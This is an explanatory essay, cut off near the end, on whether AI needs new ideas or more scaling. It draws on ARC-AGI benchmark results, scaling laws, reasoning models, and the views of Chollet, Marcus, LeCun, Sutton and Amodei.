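# Does AI need new ideas or more scale? The debate and the evidence from the ARC-AGI tests

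## What scaling means, what counts as a new idea, and what an ARC task is

AI researchers disagree about what holds present systems back. Some expect known methods to keep improving with scaling, which means using more computation, more data and larger models. Others think present systems lack some abilities that only a new idea can supply. A new idea here means a change of method that a system would not acquire through scaling alone. A third group considers this a false choice because scale and ideas depend on each other.

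The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress and for where research money goes. If scaling is enough, progress follows spending, and forecasters can estimate rough dates from budgets and chip orders. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, took this approach in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). He estimated that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If a new idea is needed, such forecasts fail because nobody can predict when it will be discovered, and funding an untried approach may do more good than building another data centre.

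Much of the argument concerns a family of tests called ARC-AGI, short for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (AGI). François Chollet published the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system learns an unfamiliar task from very little information. ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the tests, described its first competition in 2024 as a million-dollar experiment on whether AGI needs new ideas. Definitions of AGI differ, but ARC Prize means a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 99.9% on the third version of the test in one official setup and 62.7% in the other, though ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI.

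### How language models learn and how they answer

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps that turns an input into an output. Adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine what each step does, and training adjusts them. The network's architecture specifies which steps it has and how they connect. Today's leading language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, which dates from 2017.

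Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly towards values that would have given better predictions. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, interviewed in Lee's *Nathan Lambert on the rise of thinking*, called such raw models "mostly autocomplete".

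Scaling earned its reputation in pretraining, where results improved smoothly as developers spent more. In Amodei's made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each gain of 20 percentage points requires a tenfold increase in training cost.

After pretraining, developers can train a model further with reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For earlier chatbots, this training relied mainly on human ratings. From 2024, several companies applied the method to problems with checkable answers. This produced reasoning models, which are language models that write out long intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

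The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek gave its pretrained model, V3, problems that a program could check by matching the answer or running the code. It rewarded the model only for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The model learned to reason at length without any human-written reasoning to copy. This first version, R1-Zero, wrote poorly and mixed languages. For the finished model, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the company first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning and then alternated further reinforcement learning with ordinary training on selected answers.

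Reasoning models also made it easier to add test-time compute, which is the computation a system uses while answering a question rather than during training. A developer can increase it by letting the model write longer chains of thought, or by generating many answers and choosing among them. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC task with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode built for longer reasoning, used 138,000 tokens on the same task.

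So a developer can now scale pretraining, reinforcement learning or test-time compute, and a statement about "scaling" may be true of one and false of another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this point in December 2024 in a passage that Willison quoted on his blog. Clark granted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but he thought scaling was continuing if one counted the compute used after training.

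### Three grades of novelty

"New idea" is at least as loose a term. The debate often runs together changes of three different depths.

The deepest kind of new idea is a new architecture, such as the transformer, or a new way of learning. A shallower kind is a new method for training a model or producing answers with an existing architecture. Examples are reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, and test-time training, in which a system adjusts a model's weights on the examples of the task it is about to solve. The shallowest kind is engineering that achieves the same result with fewer resources, for instance by using memory or chips more efficiently.

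Amodei expresses engineering gains as compute multipliers. A twofold multiplier lets a developer reach 40% on the imaginary coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. By Amodei's account, companies regularly find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of 2 and occasionally of 10. A developer without such a gain could have achieved the same result by spending more. A new idea in the strict sense produces a result that the old method could not have produced on any budget. This criterion is clear but hard to apply, because nobody has ever spent an unlimited sum on the old method to see where it stops improving.

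The grades are also hard to separate. DeepSeek's V3 uses a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. Amodei lists DeepSeek's advances with this design among innovations "mostly focused on engineering efficiency". *Bridging Technology and Humanities* (2025), a study of how DeepSeek's model might help social scientists, treats the same design as architectural.

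Whether reasoning models count as a new idea or as more scale depends on how new an idea has to be. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on unpublished ARC-AGI-1 tasks, where the company's GPT-4o had reached 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) concluded that "architecture is everything". It argued that more computation on GPT-4 would not have produced such a result, and that further progress was "about new ideas". Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described the same line of models as still "just" large language models with reinforcement learning added. McAleese attributed o3's lead over its predecessor o1 to more of that training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*.

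Both accounts can be true, depending on what counts as a new idea. If only a new architecture counts, there was no new idea here, as far as outsiders can tell. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 are both transformers, and DeepSeek made R1 by training a model it already had. Reinforcement learning was not new either, since DeepMind had used it years earlier for AlphaGo, its Go-playing program. But an idea did make the difference if a new recipe counts, because years of larger pretrained models had barely raised the score. Once OpenAI had the recipe, the step from o1 to o3 was mostly scaling, according to McAleese.

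An idea's depth is also a poor guide to its importance. Chollet and colleagues rank the invention and scaling of chain-of-thought reasoning alongside the invention and scaling of transformers, although chain-of-thought reasoning is only a recipe by the grades above. Amodei calls the same development a new paradigm, but he found R1 much less interesting as an innovation than V3 because R1 essentially repeated what OpenAI had done with o1. Whether progress needed a new idea therefore depends on which grade of idea is meant, and on whether the claim is about the first system of its kind or a later, larger one.

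### What an ARC task looks like

The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 rows and 30 columns, where each cell has one of ten colours. Each task shows a few worked examples, usually about three, that pair an input grid with the output grid a hidden rule makes from it. The test-taker has to infer the rule and build the output grid for a new test input. The test-taker has two attempts, and an answer counts only if it matches the correct grid exactly in size, colour and position. People see the grids as colours on a screen, while language models usually receive them as lists of numbers.

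An invented task shows how this works. Zero stands for the black background and every other digit for a colour.

```
Pair 1       Pair 2       Pair 3       Test

2 0 2        5 0 0        0 0 0        3 0 3
0 0 0        5 5 0        0 0 7        0 0 0
0 0 0        0 0 0        0 0 0        3 3 0

gives        gives        gives        gives
2 2          5 5 5        7            ?
```

Each output repeats the colour of its input and has one cell for every coloured cell in the input. Pairs 1 and 3 would also fit a rule of one output cell per separate object, since pair 1 has two separate cells and an output of two, and pair 3 has one cell and an output of one. Pair 2 doesn't fit that rule, because its three cells touch and so form a single object, yet its output has three cells. The test grid has four coloured cells in three objects, so the answer is a single row of four, 3 3 3 3. Someone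 who counted objects would answer 3 3 3 and score nothing. The correct row is also wider than the test grid, so the test-taker must work out the size of the output as well as its contents.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has an even smaller example, in which one coloured cell in a two-by-two grid spreads to fill the whole grid. Most real tasks are harder than either example. The test is unusual because every task has its own rule. Someone who works out that one task is about counting cells still does not know the rule of the next, which may involve completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line until it hits an obstacle.

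Solving such puzzles still takes some prior knowledge, which the designers try to limit to core knowledge, a notion from the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. People have this knowledge at birth or acquire it in early childhood, typically before the age of four. It covers the ideas that objects persist and hold together and that some things act with a purpose, along with small numbers and simple geometry such as symmetry or inside and outside. The designers leave out language and cultural symbols because, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a test that used written English would partly measure how much English the test-taker had seen. For the third version, they even excluded letters, numerals, pictures of keys and the convention that green means "go".

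ARC Prize sums up its design principle as "easy for humans, hard for AI" and reports that humans solve 100% of the tasks, but that figure describes groups of people. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and together solved all of them. For the second version, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2*, had two to ten members of the public try each task and kept only the tasks that at least two of them solved. Across all attempts, these people got 66% of the test grids right. In a New York University study of the first version, cited in the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks. A typical person would therefore score well below the 100% human line that charts of ARC results often show.

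### Public and hidden tasks

ARC tasks must be new to the system being tested, so ARC Prize publishes only some of them. Anyone may train on the public training tasks and practise on the public evaluation tasks. Scores on a private set, which very few people have access to, decide the prize competition.

The semi-private set lies between them and produces most of the scores that appear in the news. Commercial models run on their makers' servers, so ARC Prize cannot test them without sending the tasks there. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires these companies to agree to keep no data, but it concedes that some tasks may still leak over time. It also relies on releasing new versions about once a year. The sizes below come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* and, for the third version, Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*.

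| Version | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (tasks) | 400 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (tasks) | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (games) | none | 25, as a demonstration | 55 | 55 |

Scores from different sets are not always comparable. In ARC-AGI-1 the public evaluation tasks are easier than the semi-private ones, while in ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder. The designers matched the sets closely only in ARC-AGI-2, where human accuracy differs by no more than one percentage point between sets. Private sets also become less reliable with repeated use. Four competitions used the same 100 private tasks from ARC-AGI-1, and the organisers gave entrants about 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the tasks. Keeping tasks private also doesn't stop a developer from training a model on many similar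 ones.

### The three versions and the organisation behind them

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) consists of grid tasks, most of which depend on a single rule. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) keeps the format but combines several rules in one task or makes a rule depend on its context. It also drops the tasks that exhaustive computer search had solved. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize introduced on 25 March 2026 in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal.

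A person needs about 30 seconds for a task from the first version and about 5 minutes for one from the second, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2* gives a shorter average for the second version, 2.7 minutes. By either estimate, the later tasks require deliberate thought, while people can solve many of the earlier ones almost at a glance.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs all three, is a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in April 2024. Greg Kamradt is its president. Its donors are individuals, foundations and AI companies, including companies whose models it tests. Under its policy, donors have no access to hidden tasks and no say over what it publishes, and three outside academics review its methods. It normally tests a commercial model in a single run, without averaging over repeated attempts, and caps the cost of each run on semi-private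 tasks at $10,000.

The Foundation also has its own view in the debate that its tests inform. Its page on ARC-AGI-1 includes the line "New ideas still needed", and its competitions exist to encourage such ideas. Others can check much of its measurement because it publishes its testing code and, for the third version, replays of individual games. But its explanations of why a score rose are interpretations by a participant in the debate.

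## The case that new ideas are needed

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two questions: whether more computation will keep producing gains, and whether those gains will lead to general intelligence. Someone who thinks AI needs new ideas can answer yes to the first and no to the second. Chollet and Knoop doubt that scaling alone is enough, as do the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, but they disagree about what is missing.

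### Skill and what it costs

Chollet's argument starts from a distinction between skill and intelligence, which he drew in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the 2019 paper that introduced ARC. Skill is how well a system performs a task, and intelligence is how efficiently it gains skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers prepared for. A system can be skilled without being intelligent because developers can "buy" skill, as ARC Prize puts it, with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge. For example, if a programmer wrote out the best reply to every position in noughts and crosses, the program would never lose, but it could not learn another game.

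The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* summarises a talk in which Chollet compared skill to travelling on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places.

The 2019 paper turns the distinction into a formula. In simplified form, for a single task, it is:

```
                 skill gained × generalisation difficulty
intelligence  =  ----------------------------------------
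                           priors + experience
```

- Skill gained is the level of performance the system reaches on the task.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that practice left open. It is 0 if practice covered everything the task requires and 1 if practice gave no help.
- Priors are the useful information the system had before it started learning, whether from evolution or from a programmer.
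- Experience is the useful information it took in while learning. Only information that is new to the learner counts, so a thousand near-identical practice games may add very little.

Chollet measures the last three in terms of program length. If the shortest program that plays a new board game well is 1,000 bits long, a learner that already has 200 of those bits has priors of 0.2. The full formula also averages over many tasks and the different courses of training a learner might receive.

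Now take two learners that both end up winning 80% of their games. The numbers are invented.

| | Skill gained | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.80 |
| Learner B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9 = 0.09 |

Learner A practised on a few games and had to work out half of the solution for itself, while Learner B practised on nearly every situation in the test. They would tie on an ordinary leaderboard, but A scores about nine times as high on Chollet's measure. If B's practice had covered the whole game, its generalisation difficulty and its score would both be zero, however often it won. The formula doesn't include computation or money, so a learner could use a great deal of both on three examples without lowering its score.

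Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task and companies rarely disclose their training data. ARC is a practical substitute that tries to limit a system's priors to core knowledge and its experience to a few examples. These limits work best for a system that starts from nothing. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the internet, and an ARC score measures its skill without adjusting for that training.

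The definition is also open to dispute. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning shows intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence amounts to nothing more. Chollet contrasts two traditions in AI. He traces the goal of automating tasks that people already do to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and the goal of solving new problems without preparation to another pioneer, John McCarthy. Chollet sides with McCarthy, but an employer who wants a machine to process invoices may reasonably side with Minsky, since skill gained through extensive preparation is good enough for that job.

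### Why more pretraining may not help

To show that language models lack intelligence in his sense, Chollet needs both the formula and a claim about where their skill comes from.

During pretraining, a model absorbs many patterns from text. In an interview recounted in Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI*, Knoop described language models as "effectively doing very high dimensional memorization". Given a question, the model retrieves similar patterns and blends them into an answer. Critics of scaling call this interpolation, the mathematical term for estimating an unknown value from known ones on either side. For example, someone who knows that it was 10 degrees at noon and 14 at two o'clock would guess 12 for one o'clock.

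More pretraining adds known points and packs them more closely, so more questions fall near one and scores on most tests rise. But the model still answers in the same way, and a question far from every known point still gets a poor answer. Ordinary pretrained models also keep their weights fixed after training, so an unfamiliar question leaves no lasting change. No training set can cover every situation in advance, because the world keeps producing new ones, and on this argument more pretraining doesn't give a model the ability to adapt to them.

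Chollet distinguishes two kinds of abstraction to explain why AI models still can't answer some questions. One kind groups things by measurable similarity, as when a person recognises a face in bad light. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is good at this. The other kind finds the same structure in things that look nothing alike. For example, a procedure for sorting a list works on five names or five million numbers, however little they resemble earlier lists. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks that deep learning often struggles with this second kind and that real intelligence requires both.

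In a lecture in Seattle in August 2024, Chollet also argued that some of the models' apparent progress on known weaknesses came from human annotators patching them one at a time, which takes a lot of labour and produces brittle fixes.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, the summary of a conference talk, Chollet (2025) concluded that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". His main evidence is that pretrained models grew enormously while their ARC scores hardly moved, reaching only about 10% with OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

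*From AGI to ASI* (2026) raises a more drastic possibility, the "abstraction barrier", in which pretraining on human concepts leaves AI systems unable to form new concepts from raw data. Such a system could still adapt to a new puzzle by recombining human ideas, but it could not form a new one. The paper lists this as one way the present approach could reach a limit, but does not treat it as established.

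Chollet's conclusion applies only to pretraining, so it is narrower than the slogan "scaling is over." He makes an exception for what he calls test-time adaptation, in which a system changes its own state while it works on a task, and he credits this with the first real progress on ARC in 2024. He counts chains of thought as one form of it. His argument therefore does not rule out language models that adapt in this way.

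### Whether "interpolation" marks a limit

Critics reply that the word "interpolation" is too vague to separate what models can do from what they cannot. Both its strict sense and its loose sense have problems.

In the strict sense, a system interpolates when a new case lies inside the region that its training examples enclose. If each example has one measurement, a new example drawn from the same source as 999 others has a 99.8% chance of falling between the smallest and the largest. With 1,000 independent measurements per example, the chance that it falls within the range on all of them is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14%. With 10,000 measurements, the chance is about two in a billion. The measurements in a real photograph depend on one another, which makes the figures less extreme, but the difficulty remains. LeCun and two colleagues argued in 2021 that learning from data with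 many dimensions almost always means extrapolating, or going outside the examples. Yet image-recognition systems handle new photographs well, so in the strict sense neural networks routinely do more than interpolate.

In the loose sense, a model interpolates when it combines patterns it has learned. Those patterns can include procedures, such as carrying a digit in addition or checking a proof line by line, and combining two procedures may produce one that nobody has written down. This makes it hard to name an achievement that would not count as interpolation. A critic of scaling who counts every success as interpolation, and explains every failure by saying the task was novel, has not predicted which tasks models will fail.

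The best reply is to drop the word and keep the prediction behind it. If pretraining only widens coverage, larger models should improve on most tests but not on tasks that no developer anticipated. This prediction could have failed, but it roughly matched the ARC results through several generations of pretrained models, up to GPT-4.5.

This defends the claim about pretraining but gives less support to claims about current systems. Outsiders have not seen the training data, so they cannot tell how far an ARC task is from it. They can therefore read a high score as either adaptation or very thorough practice. Flat scores also do not show what remedy is needed, because they are equally consistent with a missing search procedure, learning rule or kind of data.

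### Deep learning combined with program search

Chollet proposes combining deep learning with program synthesis, the search for a program that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. For the invented ARC task in which each coloured cell becomes one cell of a row, a suitable program would count the coloured cells and draw a row of that length. A computer can test any candidate program on the three worked examples before answering. It would discard a program that counted objects, because that program would fail on the second example. A program that passes all three also applies its rule exactly, whatever the size of the grid.

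The search is difficult because there are so many possible programs. With 100 basic operations to choose from, there are 10 billion programs of five steps and 10²⁰ of ten. Chollet wants a neural network to guess quickly which operations are plausible at each step, so that an exact search has fewer programs to check. If the network can narrow each step to three operations, 243 programs of five steps remain, and 59,049 of ten.

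Chollet would add a growing library of reusable routines. A five-step routine that solves one task would be stored and used as a single step in later programs, so a ten-step solution may need only two stored routines. The Decoder compares this to a software engineer building on existing code. Chollet's laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build such a system. Vahdati and colleagues, who surveyed attempts on ARC, also found that the best approaches combine learned representations with explicit composition and efficient search.

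The plan shifts the problem of novelty to the network, which learns from earlier tasks what operations look plausible. If a new task resembles none of those earlier tasks, the network may leave out an operation that the solution requires, and the search will then fail however fast it runs. A wider search protects against this but requires more computation.

It is also unclear how much the proposal differs from what the large laboratories already do. Chollet describes both chain-of-thought methods and program synthesis as ways for a system to reprogram itself for each task. On that reading, a reasoning model that tries several approaches in writing is already searching for a program written in English. He can therefore treat the success of reasoning models as support for his view. But this reading also weakens the case for a separate symbolic component, because the search came from further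 training of a language model.

Knoop puts the case more bluntly: "Scale is not all you need. New ideas are needed." He said this when GPT-4o was OpenAI's leading model, before the first large jump in ARC scores. He nevertheless admires "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, which argues that general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods that rely on human insight. But he complains that researchers don't apply the lesson to their own work, because they still design architectures by hand when they could have computers search for better ones. Sequoia Capital also reports that he thinks a transformer can in principle represent long chains of deduction without error, but lacks a learning algorithm to get it there. So Knoop wants a new way of learning, the deepest grade of new idea, but leaves open whether the transformer itself must be replaced. He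 expected the solution to come from an outsider.

The demand for new ideas changed once reasoning models began to do well. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues accepted that these models can adapt to new tasks, but argued that they do so reliably only in fields their training covered well. People can reason about a game they have only just learned. The founders therefore ask for methods that separate knowledge from reasoning. Such a system would still get better at chemistry with more chemistry in its training data, but its ability to solve an unfamiliar puzzle would not depend on how many similar puzzles it had seen.

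### Marcus and LeCun on models of the world

Marcus and LeCun think the main thing AI lacks is a good world model, an account of how an environment works that a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. They propose nearly opposite ways to build one.

Marcus wants world models made of symbols. A symbolic model keeps an explicit record of the things in a situation and how they are related, and it applies general rules to that record. If Anna moves a key from the drawer to her bag, the program updates the key's entry, and every later answer about the key uses it. A language model isn't built with such a record. It has to infer the key's location from the text and from whatever its network has learned to track.

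Marcus has worried about this since long before today's language models. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he discussed small neural networks that learn to copy binary numbers. If such a network is trained only on even numbers, which always end in 0, it tends to answer 1110 when given 1111. A person sees the rule "copy each digit", which contains a variable that any digit can fill. The network learns each position separately, and its training never included a 1 in the last position. Today's language models copy odd numbers easily, but their training data includes plenty of them. The example still shows the kind of error Marcus expects wherever training leaves a gap, and why he wants rules with variables built into the system.

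At the GITEX technology summit in Dubai in December 2026, he said current systems still lack reliability and deep comprehension, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. Reliability is the more useful complaint because anyone can measure how often a system fails, while there is no agreed test for deep comprehension.

LeCun thinks systems should learn their world models, and mainly from data other than text. In February 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). In talks he has supported this view with a rough calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes and learned from them how objects behave. That is about as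 much data as all the text used to train a large language model. One person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the two quantities are not equally informative, but the comparison suggests that video holds a great deal of information that developers have not yet used.

In 2022, LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. A language model learns by predicting the next token. A video model built on the same principle would have to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree, which is impossible and mostly pointless. LeCun's design first turns each stretch of video into a compact summary, which is a list of numbers. A second network then predicts the summary of what comes next. Training compares the predicted summary with the real one, so the system can ignore the leaves and keep track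 of a passing car.

If the second network also receives a possible action, the system can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that brings it closest to its goal. A known problem is that the system can learn to give every scene the same summary. Its predictions are then always correct but useless, so training has to penalise that solution.

Robotics researchers doubt that AI can learn enough by watching. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a chapter on AI with physical bodies. The chapter argues that a system that only watches video cannot learn how to act, because it never tests its beliefs about cause and effect. It concedes, however, that a body is not strictly necessary for learning causes.

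ARC results therefore bear directly on Chollet's and Knoop's claim, which is about learning unfamiliar tasks from little information, but less directly on Marcus's and LeCun's claims. A system could master coloured grids and small games and still be unreliable in an office, as Marcus fears, or unable to predict how a glass falls off a table, as LeCun would expect.

### How many researchers agree

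The AAAI report also supplied the figure people quote most often in this debate. Its survey drew 475 respondents, and The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

Academia was the main affiliation for 67% of respondents and corporate research for 19%. About a fifth were students, and a little over half came from North America. The people who train the largest models were therefore a minority. They know the most about recent systems, but they also have the most money at stake in the answer.

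The wording of the question, which asked about "scaling up current AI approaches", matters more. TechSpot paraphrased this more narrowly, as adding computing power and data to current AI models. A respondent might have counted reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as current approaches, or thought only of larger pretrained models. The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were appearing. The field also had no agreed definition of AGI, so two people with the same expectations about the technology could have answered differently.

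Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with physical bodies. If the AGI questions worked the same way, the 76% describes only the people who picked that topic, not all 475.

The answers on reasoning support Chollet and Marcus. Of the respondents, 61.8% said that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, and 24.8% said at least three quarters. But 79% of this group said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, so specialists may have strongly influenced the result. Francesca Rossi, who led the study, shares the doubts about scale, and says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that models need "to truly understand, not just predict".

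Later surveys have used different questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May 2026 that defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median forecast for the year of that agreement, assuming it happened, was 2050.

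A date that late fits the belief that something is missing, but it fits slow investment or adoption just as well. The same experts were cautious about near-term progress. Their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 a model would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, though a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours before the poll closed in May.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone who expects scaling to succeed has as much reason as anyone to hold that view, so the result doesn't show whether these researchers think new ideas are needed.

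The most recent expert statement on scaling itself comes from a panel of 12. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the latest edition of a study of AI that Stanford University publishes every five years. The panel credits scaling with the main advances since 2021, but says that it is running short of new, high-quality data and that computation for the leading models costs too much. It expects further progress to come mainly from better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer, the last of which is itself a form of scaling. The panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, also sat on the AAAI panel, and another member, Peter Norvig, contributed to the AAAI chapter on AGI, so the two reports are not fully independent.

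## The case that scaling known methods is enough

People who expect scaling to be enough accept that AI once needed new ideas, but they think the field already has the ones that matter and now needs only more computation, data and training. Their first argument comes from the history of AI.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin" (Sutton, 2019). Computation keeps getting cheaper, he explained, but researchers planning a project of a few years treat the supply as fixed, so they try to improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but then progress levels off, and a simpler method that uses more computation does better.

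In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on searching through huge numbers of possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and they dismissed the winner as brute force. Programs succeeded at Go about 20 years later by combining search with self-play, in which a program plays against itself and learns which positions lead to wins. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words and speech sounds in a competition in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks that learn what to look for replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

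Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He advised researchers to build in only methods for making discoveries, not the discoveries themselves.

Ideas mattered in the essay's own examples, although people often cite it as proof that they don't. Self-play was an idea, and so was convolution, a network design that detects the same pattern anywhere in an image. The ideas that lost were those that wrote human knowledge of a subject into the program. The lesson is therefore a guide to which ideas researchers should pursue, but it doesn't show whether today's methods already include every idea they need. It also generalises from four fields that Sutton picked as prominent examples. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that the lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period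 in history" and might not hold for the next 70 years.

### What ten times the computation buys

Scaling laws quantify this pattern for language models. They usually describe the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, including Amodei, found that loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, data or computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been training models on too little text for their size. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of DeepMind's earlier Gopher and trained on more than four times as much text. It took about the same amount of computation to train and performed better.

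A simple form of the law is:

```
loss = E + k / C^a
```

C is the computation used in training. Researchers estimate k and a from small training runs. E is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that E is 1.7, the removable part starts at 0.5 and a is 0.15.

| Computation | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
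|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 2.05 | 12.8% |
| 100 | 1.95 | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.3% |

Each tenfold increase removes 29% of the remaining removable loss. The first lowers the loss by 0.15 and the third by only 0.07. The law itself predicts these diminishing returns, so they don't refute it. Developers value the law because it lets them estimate the result of an expensive run from cheap ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls scaling laws "planning tools" and warns readers to treat the word "law" with care.

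Lower loss need not mean better performance on unfamiliar problems. Optimists about scaling argue that text records the results of thinking, so a model that has to predict the last line of a worked sum gains from learning to do the sum. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a model can also lower it by memorising more football results. Pretrained models became much better at predicting text while their ARC scores hardly moved.

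Amodei thinks the breadth of the training data determines whether gains carry over to new tasks. In February 2026, he told Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that GPT-1, which he recalled had trained on fan fiction, did not generalise well to other text. He said GPT-2, which trained on a wide range of web pages, could continue a list of house sizes and prices without having seen that exact task, though not very accurately. The two models also differed greatly in size, so his recollection can't show how much the breadth of the data contributed.

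*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used chess to test the link between loss and later performance in a more controlled setting. The researchers pretrained small language models on records of human games, showed them examples of written-out analysis, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles with one correct solution. A model's loss on human games predicted well how many puzzles it would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with longer pretraining also improved faster. The researchers found the same pattern in a mathematics model with a billion parameters. In these experiments, lower loss helped with a new kind of task, but only one in the same field as the pretraining data was tested.

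### Scaling reinforcement learning

In the chess experiment, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added about the same number of percentage points, at least over the range the researchers measured. Developers call this pattern log-linear, and Amodei's made-up coding test also follows it.

Several companies report log-linear improvement in their own models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear gains on training tasks and smooth improvement on tasks Meta had kept out of training. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) also reports sustained log-linear improvement. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees the same pattern across a wide variety of tasks, well beyond mathematics contests.

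A percentage score can't rise for ever, so the line must eventually bend. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve instead:

```
score = start + (ceiling - start) / (1 + (M/C)^B)
```

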